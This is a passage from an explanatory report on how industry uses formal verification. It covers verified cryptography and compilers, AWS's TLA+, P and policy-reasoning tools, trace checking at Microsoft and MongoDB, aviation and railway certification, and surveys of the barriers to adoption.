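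The work exposed a missing step in an early version of ML-DSA. For rare inputs, values could leave their expected range and make the output wrong without any warning. Apple fixed the error before it reached products and judges that conventional testing would not have caught it. This is plausible, since random tests seldom hit rare combinations of values deep inside a calculation. The engineers also found a mistake in someone else's proof and repaired it for the parameters that Apple uses.

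For one part of ML-DSA, the tools could not cover every message length, so Apple relied on testing there. It also used testing and simulation to look for information leaks. Apple's proof assumes that the compiler is correct.

### What makes a good target

Verified cryptography has four advantages:

- A published standard defines the right answer, and it rarely changes.
- Very many people use the same component, so they share the cost of one proof.
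- Mistakes are expensive because attackers exploit them.
- The verified code is as fast as the code it replaces, or faster.

Another Everest product shows that a ready-made standard is helpful but not essential. Since 2021 Microsoft's Azure cloud has used Everest's parser generator, EverParse, to check the headers of every network message. No standard described the formats that the old code accepted, so the team worked them out by reading and testing that code. The team described the formats in about 5,000 lines, from which EverParse generated some 30,000 lines of verified C. The generated code stayed within the product teams' limit of a 2% loss of speed.

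The prominence of verified compilers is harder to explain. More software depends on a C compiler than on any cryptographic library, and in 2009 the definition of CompCert's version of C took only 1,100 lines of Coq. Yet Apple relied on an ordinary compiler for its verified code, and Everest delivered C so that users could keep their existing tools.

The speed gap is one reason. It matters less to a company that would otherwise run unoptimised code, as MTU did, than to one already using GCC with full optimisation. Another is that a miscompilation does most developers little harm. As Leroy points out, ordinary software teams test the compiled program, so their tests can catch the compiler's mistakes along with their own. Mainstream compilers have also improved. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the rate of wrong code from LLVM fell from about 0.2% in version 1.9 to 0.0002% in version 2.8.

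A compiler is also harder to replace than a single function. CompCert did not accept the special compiler directives that MTU had used for handling interrupts, so engineers had to write that code by hand in assembly. This was manageable for one engine controller but would be much more work for a large codebase full of such features.

Finally, a compiler needs further development even after it has been verified. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes a nuclear control system whose automatically generated C code neither CompCert nor an extended version of it, Chamois-CompCert, optimised well. Each new optimisation needs its own proof, which takes significant work and can require changes to CompCert's underlying models.

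AI may make those proofs faster to write. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes how the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 7,800-line proof for one pass of CertiRocq, another verified compiler, in about 96 hours. A comparable proof had taken the researcher several months by hand. The model could adapt that earlier proof, and the researcher stepped in when it got stuck. If the same method works for CompCert's missing optimisations, the speed gap could shrink, but companies would still have to change compilers.

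## How do cloud providers use formal methods?

A cloud storage service consists of many programs that exchange messages across many computers, any of which can fail halfway through a job. Its most dangerous bugs depend on the order of events, whereas a compiler or a cipher is a single program that turns an input into an output. Amazon Web Services (AWS) began using formal specification and model checking against such bugs in 2011. Its engineers checked only designs at first, but AWS, Microsoft and the database company MongoDB have since tried to extend the checks to the code that runs.

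### Rare events at a million requests a second

By 2013, Amazon's Simple Storage Service (S3) held two trillion objects and regularly handled 1.1 million requests per second. At that rate, a failure that occurs once in a billion requests happens about every fifteen minutes. In *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*, Newcombe, Rath and colleagues (2015) argue that people judge such odds badly. Engineers first design for the case where nothing fails, then add protection against the failures they can think of, without covering rare combinations of events.

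AWS already used design reviews, code reviews, stress tests and fault injection (deliberately causing failures), but subtle bugs still got through. Tests could cover only a few of S3's possible states, and some of the worst bugs were in the design itself, which the code implemented correctly.

Chris Newcombe, who started the effort, had assumed that formal methods suited only tiny problems. He changed his mind after the researcher Pamela Zave used the modelling language Alloy to find serious bugs in Chord, a prize-winning distributed protocol from MIT. Alloy could not express the data structures he needed, so he turned to TLA+, a specification language created by Leslie Lamport.

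### Two-phase commit in TLA+

Two-phase commit is a protocol that lets several databases agree either to make a change permanent ("commit") or to drop it ("abort"). Each database tells a coordinator when it is prepared. Once all of them are, the coordinator tells them to commit. Cirstea, Kuppe and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications*, give a compact specification with four variables:

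- rmState, the state of each database: "working", "prepared", "committed" or "aborted"
- tmState, the state of the coordinator: "init" or "done"
- tmPrepared, the set of databases the coordinator knows to be prepared
- msgs, the set of all messages sent so far

An action describes one possible step. In this one, the coordinator decides to commit:

```
TMCommit ==
  /\ tmState = "init"
  /\ tmPrepared = RM
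  /\ tmState' = "done"
  /\ msgs' = msgs \cup {[type |-> "Commit"]}
  /\ UNCHANGED <<rmState, tmPrepared>>
```

The symbol `/\` means "and", a prime marks a variable's value after the step, and RM is the set of all databases. The first two lines are conditions for the step, and the rest describe its effect. The property to check is an invariant of the whole system:

```
Consistent ==
  \A r1, r2 \in RM :
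    ~(rmState[r1] = "aborted" /\ rmState[r2] = "committed")
```

The invariant is that no two databases may end up with one aborted and the other committed. The specification allows any action whenever its conditions hold, so it already covers slow messages and unlucky timing. The model checker, TLC, starts from the initial state, takes every possible step, checks the invariant in each new state and continues until it finds no new states.

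Cirstea and colleagues describe a tempting shortcut, in which the coordinator counts "prepared" messages instead of recording who sent them. Suppose the model has this shortcut, two databases A and B, and one more action that lets a database abort on its own while it is still working. The invariant now fails, and TLC would return a trace like this one:

| Step | Event | A | B | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
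| 0 | Start | working | working | 0 |
| 1 | A prepares and sends its message | prepared | working | 0 |
| 2 | The coordinator receives the message | prepared | working | 1 |
| 3 | The message arrives again, because A resent it after a timeout | prepared | working | 2 |
| 4 | The coordinator has counted two messages and announces "commit" | prepared | working | 2 |
| 5 | A commits | committed | working | 2 |
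| 6 | B aborts | committed | aborted | 2 |

No shorter sequence of steps breaks the invariant. By default, TLC checks all shorter paths before longer ones, so the first counterexample it finds is a shortest one. If a set of names replaced the counter, A's second message would leave the set unchanged.

TLC needs a finite model, so an engineer has to choose the number of databases. A pass with three databases is strong evidence that the design would also pass with fifty, since most design errors show up in small cases, but it isn't proof.

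### What the first AWS teams found

Tim Rath designed the mechanisms that copy data between data centres in DynamoDB, a database that AWS launched in January 2012. He tested the code with a simulated network that lost, duplicated and reordered messages. He also wrote informal proofs, which exposed several bugs in early versions. Then he learned TLA+ and wrote a specification in a couple of weeks, which he checked by running the TLC model checker on a cluster of ten machines.

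TLC found a sequence of failures and recoveries that could lose customers' data. The shortest trace showing the bug had 35 steps. Extensive reviews and testing had missed it, and Rath is convinced that more reviews and testing would not have found it. Newcombe and colleagues add that AWS has often seen combinations of events at least this complicated in its running systems.

*Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (2014), an earlier version of the article, gives results for six components of four AWS systems. PlusCal is a notation closer to ordinary programming than TLA+, and a tool translates it into TLA+.

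| Design | Lines of specification | Result |
|---|---|---|
| S3: network algorithm | 804 (PlusCal) | 2 bugs, and more in proposed optimisations |
| S3: moving data in the background | 645 (PlusCal) | 1 bug, and another in its first proposed fix |
| DynamoDB: replication and group membership | 939 (TLA+) | 3 bugs |
| EBS (virtual disks): volume management | 102 (PlusCal) | 3 bugs |
| Lock manager: data structure without locks | 223 (PlusCal) | More confidence, but missed a bug |
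| Lock manager: replication and reconfiguration | 318 (TLA+) | 1 bug, and approval of a risky optimisation |

The missed bug was a liveness bug, in which something that should eventually happen never does. The engineers had checked only that nothing bad happens.

Engineers from entry level upwards learned TLA+ and got useful results in two to three weeks, some of them on evenings and weekends without training. One engineer, Bogdan Munteanu, modelled an algorithm with a bug that had surfaced only after months of testing. TLC found the bug in seconds, then showed that the team's planned fix didn't work. Newcombe promoted the method under the title "Debugging Designs" and avoided the words "formal", "verification" and "proof", because colleagues associated them with impractical work.

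These figures come from the engineers who championed TLA+, and they don't include the number of people who tried it and gave up. Bögli, Tsigkanos and Kehrer (2024) note in *A Systematic Literature Review on a Decade of Industrial TLA+ Practice* that little is known about how TLA+ is used in practice. The bugs found with TLA+ are better evidence of its value than the engineers' enthusiasm. For example, two engineers independently modelled the same algorithm in quite different styles and found the same critical bug.

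### Why AWS added P

A 2023 search of AWS's code found more than 100 TLA+ models, according to a conference talk by AWS engineers (2023). By then, the company had learned that many engineers outside the initial teams struggled to become productive with TLA+ because it resembles mathematics more than programming (Brooker and Desai, *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*). Brooker also co-wrote the 2015 article, which reported that engineers learned TLA+ and got useful results in two to three weeks. Most early adopters had chosen to learn the language, which probably explains the difference.

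AWS turned to P, a language in which engineers describe a system as state machines that send each other messages. Many Amazon developers already think of their services this way. AWS has developed P since 2019, and teams working on S3, DynamoDB, the Aurora database and the EC2 computing service use it.

P's best-known use was in changing what S3 guarantees. Until 2020, a program that overwrote an object and read it straight back could receive the old version. Preventing this required several difficult changes to the index that records where objects are. The team modelled the new protocol in P, removed several design bugs early and checked optimisations that would otherwise have been too risky. For Aurora, engineers used models in P and TLA+ to show that a commit across several machines could take 1.5 network round trips instead of two. In both cases the engineers checked a design, and other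 people then wrote or changed the code.

### Keeping the code and the model together

Engineers who hear about TLA+ usually ask how to know whether the code implements the checked design. Newcombe and colleagues answered in 2015 that they did not know. They still thought the work worthwhile, because code that faithfully implements a broken design is also broken. But even code that matches its model at first can drift from it, because developers keep changing the code and nothing fails when they don't update the model.

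Companies test for mismatches between the code and the specification because ruling them out would take a refinement proof like seL4's, which would cost too much for most large distributed systems. In trace checking, engineers log what the code does during a run and use a model checker to look for a matching path through the specification. In model-based testing, they take paths from the specification and make the code follow them.

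Microsoft has used trace checking on the Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), the software behind its tamper-proof Azure Confidential Ledger. CCF's servers agree on a shared log using a protocol based on the well-known Raft algorithm, but Microsoft had changed Raft so much that the existing proofs no longer applied. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) describes a 1,134-line specification for 2,174 lines of C++. The work exposed six serious bugs before any affected a customer. Five could have broken the servers' agreement, and one could have halted the system.

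Several of these bugs had got past ordinary tests:

- An existing test already triggered one of them, but the test's own checks were too weak to notice. The logged run did not fit the specification.
- The developers had fixed another bug, and the fix passed every test. Months later, trace checking forced them to correct the model, which then showed that the fix was itself unsafe.
- A third appeared after the team changed one line of the model to match the code. The checker returned a counterexample of 34 states, and a 150-line test confirmed that the real code had the bug.

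Microsoft now runs trace checking automatically whenever developers change CCF, so a mismatch shows up at once. Setting up the checks took about one engineer-week for a smaller specification of what CCF's clients may observe. In 2023, AWS built a similar tool, PObserve, which compares logs from tests and live systems with a P specification.

*Conformance Checking at MongoDB* (Davis, 2025) describes a failed attempt at trace checking in 2020, in which ten weeks of work produced no matching trace. Logging a consistent snapshot of a multithreaded program took a month. The specification also treated a change of leader as one step, while in the database the old leader steps down before the new one takes over. The engineers had written the specification long after the code, and for a different purpose. They also concluded that little of the work would carry over to the next specification, and stopped.

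The tracing method that Cirstea and colleagues describe avoids the snapshots, because a log may leave out some variables. The checker looks for values of the missing variables that fit the specification and accepts the log if it finds any. This means it can accept a faulty run, and it may have to search many more states. For two-phase commit with 16 databases, the checker examined 91 states when the log recorded everything and more than half a million when it recorded only event names. Even with a complete log, the method checks only the runs that happened.

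Model-based testing worked better for MongoDB. One of its products let mobile devices edit data offline and merged the changes later. An engineer, Max Hirschhorn, spent two weeks translating about 1,000 lines of merging rules into TLA+. TLC crashed on one combination of edits, which revealed an infinite recursion in the product itself. He then had TLC list all 4,913 paths through the model for three users who each make one edit to a three-element list, and turned each path into a test. These tests exercised every branch in the code, compared with 21% for the handwritten tests and 92% for millions of fuzzing runs.

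MongoDB later applied the idea to its storage engine, WiredTiger. *Towards Model-based Verification of a Key-Value Storage Engine* (2026) reports 87,143 tests, which the company can generate and run in about 40 minutes. The tests cover every reachable state of a model with two keys and two transactions, so they could miss a bug that needs a third transaction. The method also requires control over every choice the code makes, which is easy for a merging function but hard for a cluster of servers.

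### Specifications inside S3's storage code

The team behind ShardStore, the software that writes S3's data to disk, reduced drift between the specification and the code by writing both in Rust. Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues call these specifications reference models in *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node* (2021). The models have 450 lines, compared with over 40,000 in ShardStore, because they ignore disks, speed and crashes. For example, ShardStore's index is an elaborate structure spread across a disk, while its model is a simple table in memory.

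The checks run the real code and the model side by side on random sequences of operations and compare the results. The model also defines which recent writes the system may lose in a crash. Separate tools test overlapping operations by running the threads in different orders, trying every order for small pieces of code and a random selection for large ones.

One ordering of two tasks lost data. A background task had written part of the index to a new place on disk but had not yet recorded where when a second task, which reclaims unused space, ran. The second task found nothing pointing to the new data and discarded it. The tools caught the bug before any colleague reviewed the code.

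Bornholt and colleagues report that these checks kept 16 issues out of the running service, two of which were mistakes in the reference models. Two formal methods experts worked on the project full-time for nine months, and a third for three months. The models and checks are 20% of the size of the implementation, while the figures reported for fully verified storage systems are three to ten times the size of the implementation. Engineers without previous training later took over most of the upkeep, and by 2021 they had been the last to edit 18% of the checking code. Engineers must keep the models current because other tests use them in place of real components, so an outdated model breaks the build.

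ShardStore's checks apply to running code, but they only sample its behaviour. They once missed a bug because every test used such a large cache that the code for handling a cache miss never ran. A reviewer found the bug. In 2021 the team had no effective way to check crashes and overlapping operations together.

### Proofs about who may see what

AWS customers control access to their data with policies, which are lists of rules that allow or deny requests. A request succeeds if at least one rule allows it and none denies it. Suppose a policy allows requests from networks A and B, allows requests from organisation 2, and denies requests from network B unless they come from organisation 1. The policy as a whole then allows a request if

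> (network = A or network = B or organisation = 2) and not (network = B and organisation ≠ 1)

Backes, Bolignano and colleagues introduced AWS's tool Zelkova in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*. Zelkova builds such formulas and passes them to SMT solvers. To find out whether organisation 2 can get in through network B, it adds "network = B and organisation = 2". No request satisfies the combined formula, so organisation 2 can't get in that way, although the second rule alone suggests it can. This result covers every possible request. Here the solver checks a customer's settings rather than a design or a program.

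Few customers would write a specification for their own access policies, so AWS stopped asking for one. Its Access Analyzer service instead lists who outside a customer's account has access, and the customer decides whether each entry is intended. This approach explains much of the scale at which AWS uses formal methods. *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers* reports about a billion calls a day to just one solver, cvc5, across several Amazon services.

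Automatic checks still need definitions. Zelkova, for example, treats a policy as "public" if, among other conditions, it admits more than a set number of internet addresses (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024, *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies*). The checks also need to be fast, because if the solvers take too long, AWS treats the data as public as a precaution, which can lock out legitimate users. When a newer solver proved slower on some queries, AWS added it alongside the old one instead of replacing it.

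*Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, a talk by outsiders who built a simplified version of Zelkova, argues that formal guarantees are probably unnecessary for access policies. That may be true of short policies, but the case for a solver is stronger when many rules interact, because a single "deny" can change the effect of every other line.

Zelkova's answers are only useful if its formulas match how AWS actually evaluates a policy. The authorization engine does that evaluation, and AWS's systems call it a billion times a second. *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization* describes how engineers spent four years replacing the engine with one written in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. They proved properties of the code itself, and a compiler then turned it into readable Java.

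The new engine had to behave exactly like the old one, because customers depended on that behaviour. To check that the specification described it correctly, the team compared the results with 10¹⁵ production samples, about twelve days of traffic. AWS deployed the engine in 2024 without incident, and it ran three times as fast as the old one. In a talk, AWS engineers put the gain at 65% (AWS, 2024), which is consistent with this if they meant 65% less time. The proof also lets the team optimise the engine further without fear of changing its decisions. The team still has to trust the translation to Java, although the comparison tested it heavily.

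For Cedar, a policy language that customers can use in their own applications, AWS chose a less laborious method. *Cedar* explains that the developers proved security properties of a model written in Dafny, not of the Rust production code. They then ran millions of random policies and requests through both and compared the answers to check that the code matched the model. A Cedar developer's 2023 HCSS talk, *Verification-Guided Development of the Cedar Authorization Language*, mentions dozens of bugs, some in the model and some in the code. The team has since moved the model to the proof assistant Lean. Lean proofs tend to be longer because Dafny's solver fills in more steps, but Lean checks proofs and runs the comparison tests faster.

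### Noise, hypervisors and faster encryption

AWS also proves properties of small pieces of running code when a mistake would be hard to notice. One example is SampCert, which generates random noise for differential privacy. This technique adds noise to statistics so that they reveal almost nothing about any one person. Formally, a method M has this property with privacy loss ε if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one person's record and any set S of results:

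> P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S]

Real programs can violate this even when the mathematics is right. The researcher Ilya Mironov showed that rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic can reveal the original value. Tests can easily miss this, because slightly wrong noise still looks like noise. SampCert's developers wrote more than 12,000 lines of proof in Lean to show that their programs draw noise from exactly the right distribution. According to slides by Lean's developers, SampCert generates one common type of noise more than twice as fast as the library diffprivlib. AWS uses SampCert in Clean Rooms, a service for analysing data that several companies share. A special tool converts the Lean code into the version that runs, so users have to trust that tool.

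Brooker and Desai give two further examples. The team behind Firecracker, which runs customers' virtual machines, used a tool called Kani to prove key properties of the Rust code that handles requests from those machines. Another team made RSA encryption up to 94% faster on one of Amazon's own processors and proved the optimised code correct in the proof assistant HOL Light. According to the same Lean slides, Microsoft's engineers are rewriting SymCrypt, the company's main cryptographic library, in Rust and verifying the code in Lean as they write it.

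### Outages without a logic bug

A cloud service can fail even when every part of it behaves as specified. For example, if a server slows down briefly, its clients may give up waiting and resend their requests. The added load slows the server further, and the slowdown can persist long after the original cause has gone. In 2015, Newcombe and colleagues knew of no practical way to predict this from a model.

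Brooker and Desai now count such failures among the most important causes of cloud downtime. AWS studies them with simulations, some of which reuse its TLA+ and P models to estimate how long requests will take. These simulations are still expensive and at an early stage. Retrying after a timeout is still common advice, though it can trigger these failures.

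## Why did aircraft and railway makers adopt formal methods, and how far?

Unlike AWS, which could decide for itself how much of a service to verify, an aircraft maker cannot sell an airliner until a regulator accepts the evidence for its software. Producing that evidence costs so much that a proof can be a cheaper way to supply some of it. Railway signalling companies work under similar rules. Both industries took up formal methods early, but only for some of their software.

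### What airborne software has to pass

The standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the US body RTCA published in 2011 and its European counterpart EUROCAE issued as ED-12C. In an advisory circular, the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the US Federal Aviation Administration accepts DO-178C as one way, though not the only way, to meet its rules. The standard sorts software into levels by the harm a failure could do, and the testing duties grow with the level:

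| Level | Worst effect of a failure | How much of the code the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Every condition must affect its decision independently |
| B | Hazardous | Every decision must go both ways |
| C | Major | Every statement must run |
| D | Minor | No requirement |

A company writes high-level requirements, breaks them into low-level requirements for individual functions, and then writes and compiles the code. Reviewers check each step against the one before. Engineers also test the compiled program against both sets of requirements, with normal and abnormal inputs, and measure how much of the code the tests exercised (structural coverage).

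Suppose a Level A program allows reverse thrust if "wheels on ground and (lever pulled or override set)". Engineers must show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome while the other two stay the same. This takes at least four tests out of eight possible combinations, and they must do the same for every decision in the program.

In *Testing or Formal Verification* (2013), Moy, Ledinot and colleagues from Airbus and elsewhere cite projects that spent up to seven times as much on verification as on all other development. They also report that no deaths had resulted from wrongly implemented software requirements since DO-178B, the previous version of the avionics software standard, appeared in 1992. So the testing regime worked, but it was expensive. A proof in aviation therefore only has to cost less than the tests it replaces, whereas in most industries it has to justify its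 whole cost.

### How proof gained certification credit

DO-178B mentioned formal methods only briefly, as a possible alternative method. Companies that wanted certification credit, meaning a regulator's acceptance of a proof in place of required testing, had to make the case themselves. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011), a set of conference slides, quotes a complaint that there were no objective criteria for judging a formal methods project.

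DO-333, a supplement published with DO-178C, supplied the criteria for using formal methods. It covers deductive proof, model checking and abstract interpretation. An abstract interpreter runs a program on ranges of values instead of single values. If an input lies between 0 and 10, the tool calculates that twice the input lies between 0 and 20, and so on through the program. It can then show that no run divides by zero or reads outside an array. The ranges may be wider than the real ones, so the tool can raise false alarms, but a sound tool misses no real error of the kind it checks for.

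### Replacing a test with a proof

Consider a function that limits a control command *x* to 30 degrees either way. Its low-level requirement has three cases:

> if *x* < −30, the result is −30
>
> if −30 ≤ *x* ≤ 30, the result is *x*
>
> if *x* > 30, the result is 30

Brown, Delseny and colleagues, in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, describe the proposals for DO-333 as members of the group that drafted it. Their account and Moy and Ledinot's describe these duties for a company that wants to prove this requirement instead of testing it:

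1. **Write the requirement in a formal notation and review it.** People have to check that the formula matches the requirement in ordinary language.
2. **Justify the method.** The company must show that its analysis is sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it may be false. This excludes many popular bug-finding tools.
3. **Prove the requirement and justify every assumption.** If the proof relies on a sensor's range, someone has to show that the sensor stays within it.
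4. **Show that the requirements are complete.** The cases must cover all inputs and fix the output for each. The three cases above look complete, but floating-point arithmetic has a special value, "not a number", which results from calculations such as 0 divided by 0. It fails all three comparisons. The engineers must add a fourth case or show that this value never arrives.
5. **Check the flow of data.** The result should depend only on *x*. If the code also reads the airspeed, either a requirement is missing or the code is wrong.
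6. **Look for code that serves no requirement.** DO-333 assigns this to human review or to non-formal analysis, because no practical tool can find all unreachable code without drowning its users in false alarms.
7. **Show that the compiled program keeps the property.** Engineers usually prove things about source code, but the aircraft runs the compiler's output.

Steps 3 to 6 replace structural coverage, the percentage of code that tests have run. That percentage can't measure a proof, which covers every run. But measuring coverage also exposes forgotten requirements and leftover code, which a proof of the stated requirements would miss. Under the draft that Brown and colleagues describe, a company that cannot show completeness has to go back to measuring structural coverage, which requires tests.

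Brown and colleagues also state that testing remains mandatory and is still the main way to verify the compiled program.

### Airbus and Dassault

Airbus began moving formal verification from research to its software teams in 2001, ten years before DO-333, and negotiated the use of proof with the certification authorities. Unit proof, its main technique for checking what functions do, has replaced some unit tests for parts of the critical software on the A380, the A400M military transport and the A350. During detailed design, an engineer writes each function's requirements as preconditions, postconditions and a list of permitted data flows. Once the C code has been produced, a tool extracts its data flows, the engineer compares them with the design, and the tool tries to prove the postconditions. Airbus also analyses the compiler's output to confirm that the properties proved for the C code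 still hold.

Moy and Ledinot report that unit proof takes less effort overall than unit testing, even with the extra checks, mainly because the tool can rerun the proofs after a change. They give no figure for the saving. Airbus wrote its high-level requirements in ordinary language, so it still relied on testing to check that the functions worked together.

Airbus also uses static analysis to calculate the longest time a program can take and the most stack memory it can use. A flight-control program must finish each calculation before the next one is due, and timing tests may miss the slowest path. Other tools look for rounding errors and run-time errors such as overflows. Airbus uses these analyses in addition to testing.

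Since 2004, a team at Dassault Aviation has experimented with formally verifying the flight-control software in the company's Falcon business jets. The team works on units of about 50,000 lines of C, which a tool generates from a graphical model. The model contains a few hundred assertions, for example that the argument of a library function stays within its permitted range. Dassault reports that abstract interpretation proved about 85% of them and a deductive verifier proved the rest.

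An expert spent about a person-month setting up the analysis, mostly finding a few extra assertions that the tools needed. For example, if *x* lies between −10 and 10, a simple range analysis may compute a range of −100 to 100 for *x* times *x*, and then warn that a later square root could receive a negative number. An assertion that the product is never negative removes the false alarm.

Control engineers had done this check by hand, which took about a person-month for every release. Proof therefore saves nothing on the first release and roughly a person-month on each later one, until someone substantially changes the algorithms. Dassault had never done this check by testing, so the saving is relative to manual review. It is also small next to the cost of certifying an aircraft.

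A verified compiler could help with step 7. Moy and Ledinot note that, because of the effort involved, companies rarely qualify a compiler and instead examine its output. The verified compiler CompCert, which has earned credit on ATR's regional aircraft, offers an alternative.

### The B method on the Paris Metro

Railway companies went further than Airbus in one respect, because they generated code from the specification instead of checking code that programmers wrote separately. Ter Beek and colleagues list systems that engineers built this way with the B method, including train protection on Line A of the Paris regional network, the driverless Paris Metro line 14, later systems derived from line 14's on line 1 and New York's Canarsie line, and the shuttle at Roissy airport.

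Development in B starts with an abstract machine, which consists of some variables, an invariant and a set of operations. For example, suppose a track has blocks numbered 1 to *n*, a train stands in block *t*, and Occ is the set of blocks that other trains occupy. An operation tells the train how far it may go, which can be any block *m* that satisfies:

> *t* ≤ *m* ≤ *n*, and no block from *t*+1 to *m* is in Occ

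This statement gives no method for finding *m*. The next version replaces the set with an array that a computer can store, and adds an invariant that links the two:

> busy[*b*] = true exactly when *b* is in Occ

It also replaces the free choice of *m* with a loop that starts at *m* = *t* and adds 1 as long as there is a next block and that block is not busy. The tool generates the conditions that the engineers must prove, namely that the loop stops, that it passes only free blocks, and that its answer is one the abstract operation allows. This is refinement, as in the seL4 proof, but here the engineers write each version to fit the one above it. They continue until a version uses only ordinary programming constructs, and a translator turns that version into a language such as Ada or C.

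The abstract operation also allows *m* = *t* every time, so a railway where no train ever moved would satisfy it. That is acceptable for a safety requirement because a stopped train is usually safe, which makes railways easier to specify than aircraft. Engineers need a separate requirement to ensure that trains run.

The program also needs correct data about each line, such as the length of its blocks and the position of its signals. Alstom and Siemens check this data with formal tools, which lets a company prove a general product once and reuse it on different lines. Engineers used B to analyse Alstom's U400 train control system as a whole, and the system runs on about 100 metro lines.

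The European standard EN 50128 does for railway software what DO-178C does for aviation software. It "highly recommends" formal methods for software at its two top safety levels, SIL 3 and SIL 4, where the accepted rate of dangerous failures is between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ per hour. A company can choose other techniques but has to justify them.

Evidence of savings is thin here too. Prover, which sells signalling verification tools, reports that formal verification cuts on-site testing by up to half and always finds errors, even in systems that have already gone through regular verification. Ter Beek and colleagues know of only one cost-benefit analysis of formal methods that follows the EU's guidelines, and it concerns railways.

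### Where adoption stopped

Even at Airbus, proof covers individual functions in parts of the critical software. At Level D, a company doesn't have to test low-level requirements, so a unit proof would replace no required testing. Moy and Ledinot observe that errors in aircraft already in service tend to come from the requirements rather than the code, and proof does little about such errors. Writing requirements formally helps only when they contradict each other or leave gaps.

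Changing approved software is expensive because the FAA's circular requires a company to analyse the impact of each change and repeat the affected verification. Proofs that a tool can rerun make this cheaper. But the same rules discourage a company from introducing proof on an existing aircraft. It may keep its old DO-178B process for changes, but it may use formal methods within that process only if the FAA accepted them there on an earlier project. Otherwise, to use them, it must bring all its processes up to DO-178C, including those for qualifying tools, which a company planning a modest change has little reason to do.

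Qualifying a tool means showing the regulator that the company can rely on its output without checking it. DO-178C has five levels of qualification, and a tool that generates Level A code must meet the strictest because its mistakes can end up in the aircraft. A verification tool can at worst miss an error, so it needs only the fourth or fifth. Even so, NASA's *DO-330 Case Studies* report that formal methods tools have rarely gone through qualification. Between 2014 and 2016, NASA paid the avionics company Rockwell Collins to simulate the qualification of one model checker, Kind 2, so that others would have an example. Some vendors now do part of the work. AbsInt's *Relation to safety standards* describes the qualification data that comes with its tools for checking timing, stack use and run-time errors.

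Contracts are probably another obstacle, since aircraft makers buy much of their software from suppliers. The FAA can ask an applicant for all the data behind a claim, including tool qualification records. An aircraft maker that wants credit for a supplier's proof therefore needs a contract covering the specification, assumptions and those records as well as the code.

### AI-written code and proofs

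In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) proposes that "tools whose outputs are fully and independently verified may not require qualification". If a safety-related activity relies on a tool's output without such a check, EASA proposes that the company qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The paper covers AI-based tools in general but does not mention generated code or proofs, and EASA offers it for discussion, not as a rule.

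This principle would favour using AI for proofs, because a company could plausibly qualify the proof checker and leave the AI model unqualified. In *AI-Based Tooling*, Charrier (2026), an engineer at Wind River, which makes operating systems for aircraft, asks whether an AI tool can earn certification credit without human involvement, given that its results are probabilistic. Qualifying the proof checker would also answer this objection, because the checker's results are not probabilistic. The principle would help much less with AI-written specifications, because step 1 still requires human review.

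More detailed guidance is coming. Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, lists "trustworthy AI tools" among the agency's work for 2024 to 2027. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), slides from a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, cites a draft international standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. The slides also give the end of 2026 as the planned date for the aviation standard ED-324, but the EUROCAE group responsible for it deals mainly with aircraft and ground systems that contain AI, rather than with using AI to write conventional software.

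AdaCore's *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software* already advertises a product that pairs AI-generated code with proofs in SPARK, the company's deductive verifier.

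## What has kept most of industry from adopting formal methods?

An aircraft maker can offset the cost of a proof by avoiding tests that a regulator would otherwise require. Most software companies have no such regulator, so a proof has to justify its cost in some other way. Researchers have been asking since the early 1990s why so few companies adopt formal methods, and their respondents keep naming much the same obstacles. But almost all of those respondents already knew the methods, so their answers are better evidence of why the work is hard than of why most companies never start.

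### The obstacles that specialists name

For *Study on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods*, Davis (2013) interviewed 31 people from nine organisations in American aerospace, including NASA, Boeing and the FAA. The US Air Force Research Laboratory funded the study. Eleven of the interviewees worked at the avionics company Rockwell Collins, as Davis did. Fourteen were experts, nine were novices, and the rest used formal methods or managed people who did. Asked an open question about barriers, they made 120 comments. The most common topic was education, which 20 people raised in 27 comments. Seven comments concerned scaling the methods up, seven concerned decision makers who saw no advantage over testing, and only five concerned cost. Five people said the tools were hard to use, and three of them named no other barrier.

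Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol (2020), in *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, sent 30 questions to 170 prominent specialists and got 130 replies, three of them from winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. One question listed possible reasons why industry does not use formal methods more widely, and each expert could tick up to 12. These are some of the results:

| Limiting factor | Experts who ticked it |
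|---|---|
| Engineers lack proper training | 71.5% |
| Academic tools have limitations and no professional maintenance | 66.9% |
| Formal methods fit poorly into the industrial design process | 66.9% |
| The learning curve is steep | 63.8% |
| Developers are reluctant to change how they work | 62.3% |
| Many companies pay too little attention to quality and security | 56.2% |
| Formal methods cost too much, with no perceived immediate added value | 26.9% |
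| Formal methods are too slow for time-to-market pressure | 17.7% |

The experts also blamed their own community, with two-thirds agreeing that most academic researchers in the field put too little effort into usable and robust tools. Many commented that universities reward new results and give little credit or money for maintaining software.

Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2020) ran a broader survey for *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering*. Between August 2017 and March 2019 they advertised an online questionnaire in professional groups and on mailing lists. They estimate that the advertisements reached up to 20,000 people, and 216 answered, 180 of whom had already applied formal methods. Respondents rated scaling up to large systems the toughest of seven obstacles, followed by skills and education. Those who planned to use formal methods less in future put poor tools first. Several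 respondents also named the difficulty of fitting the methods into an existing development process, which the questionnaire had left out.

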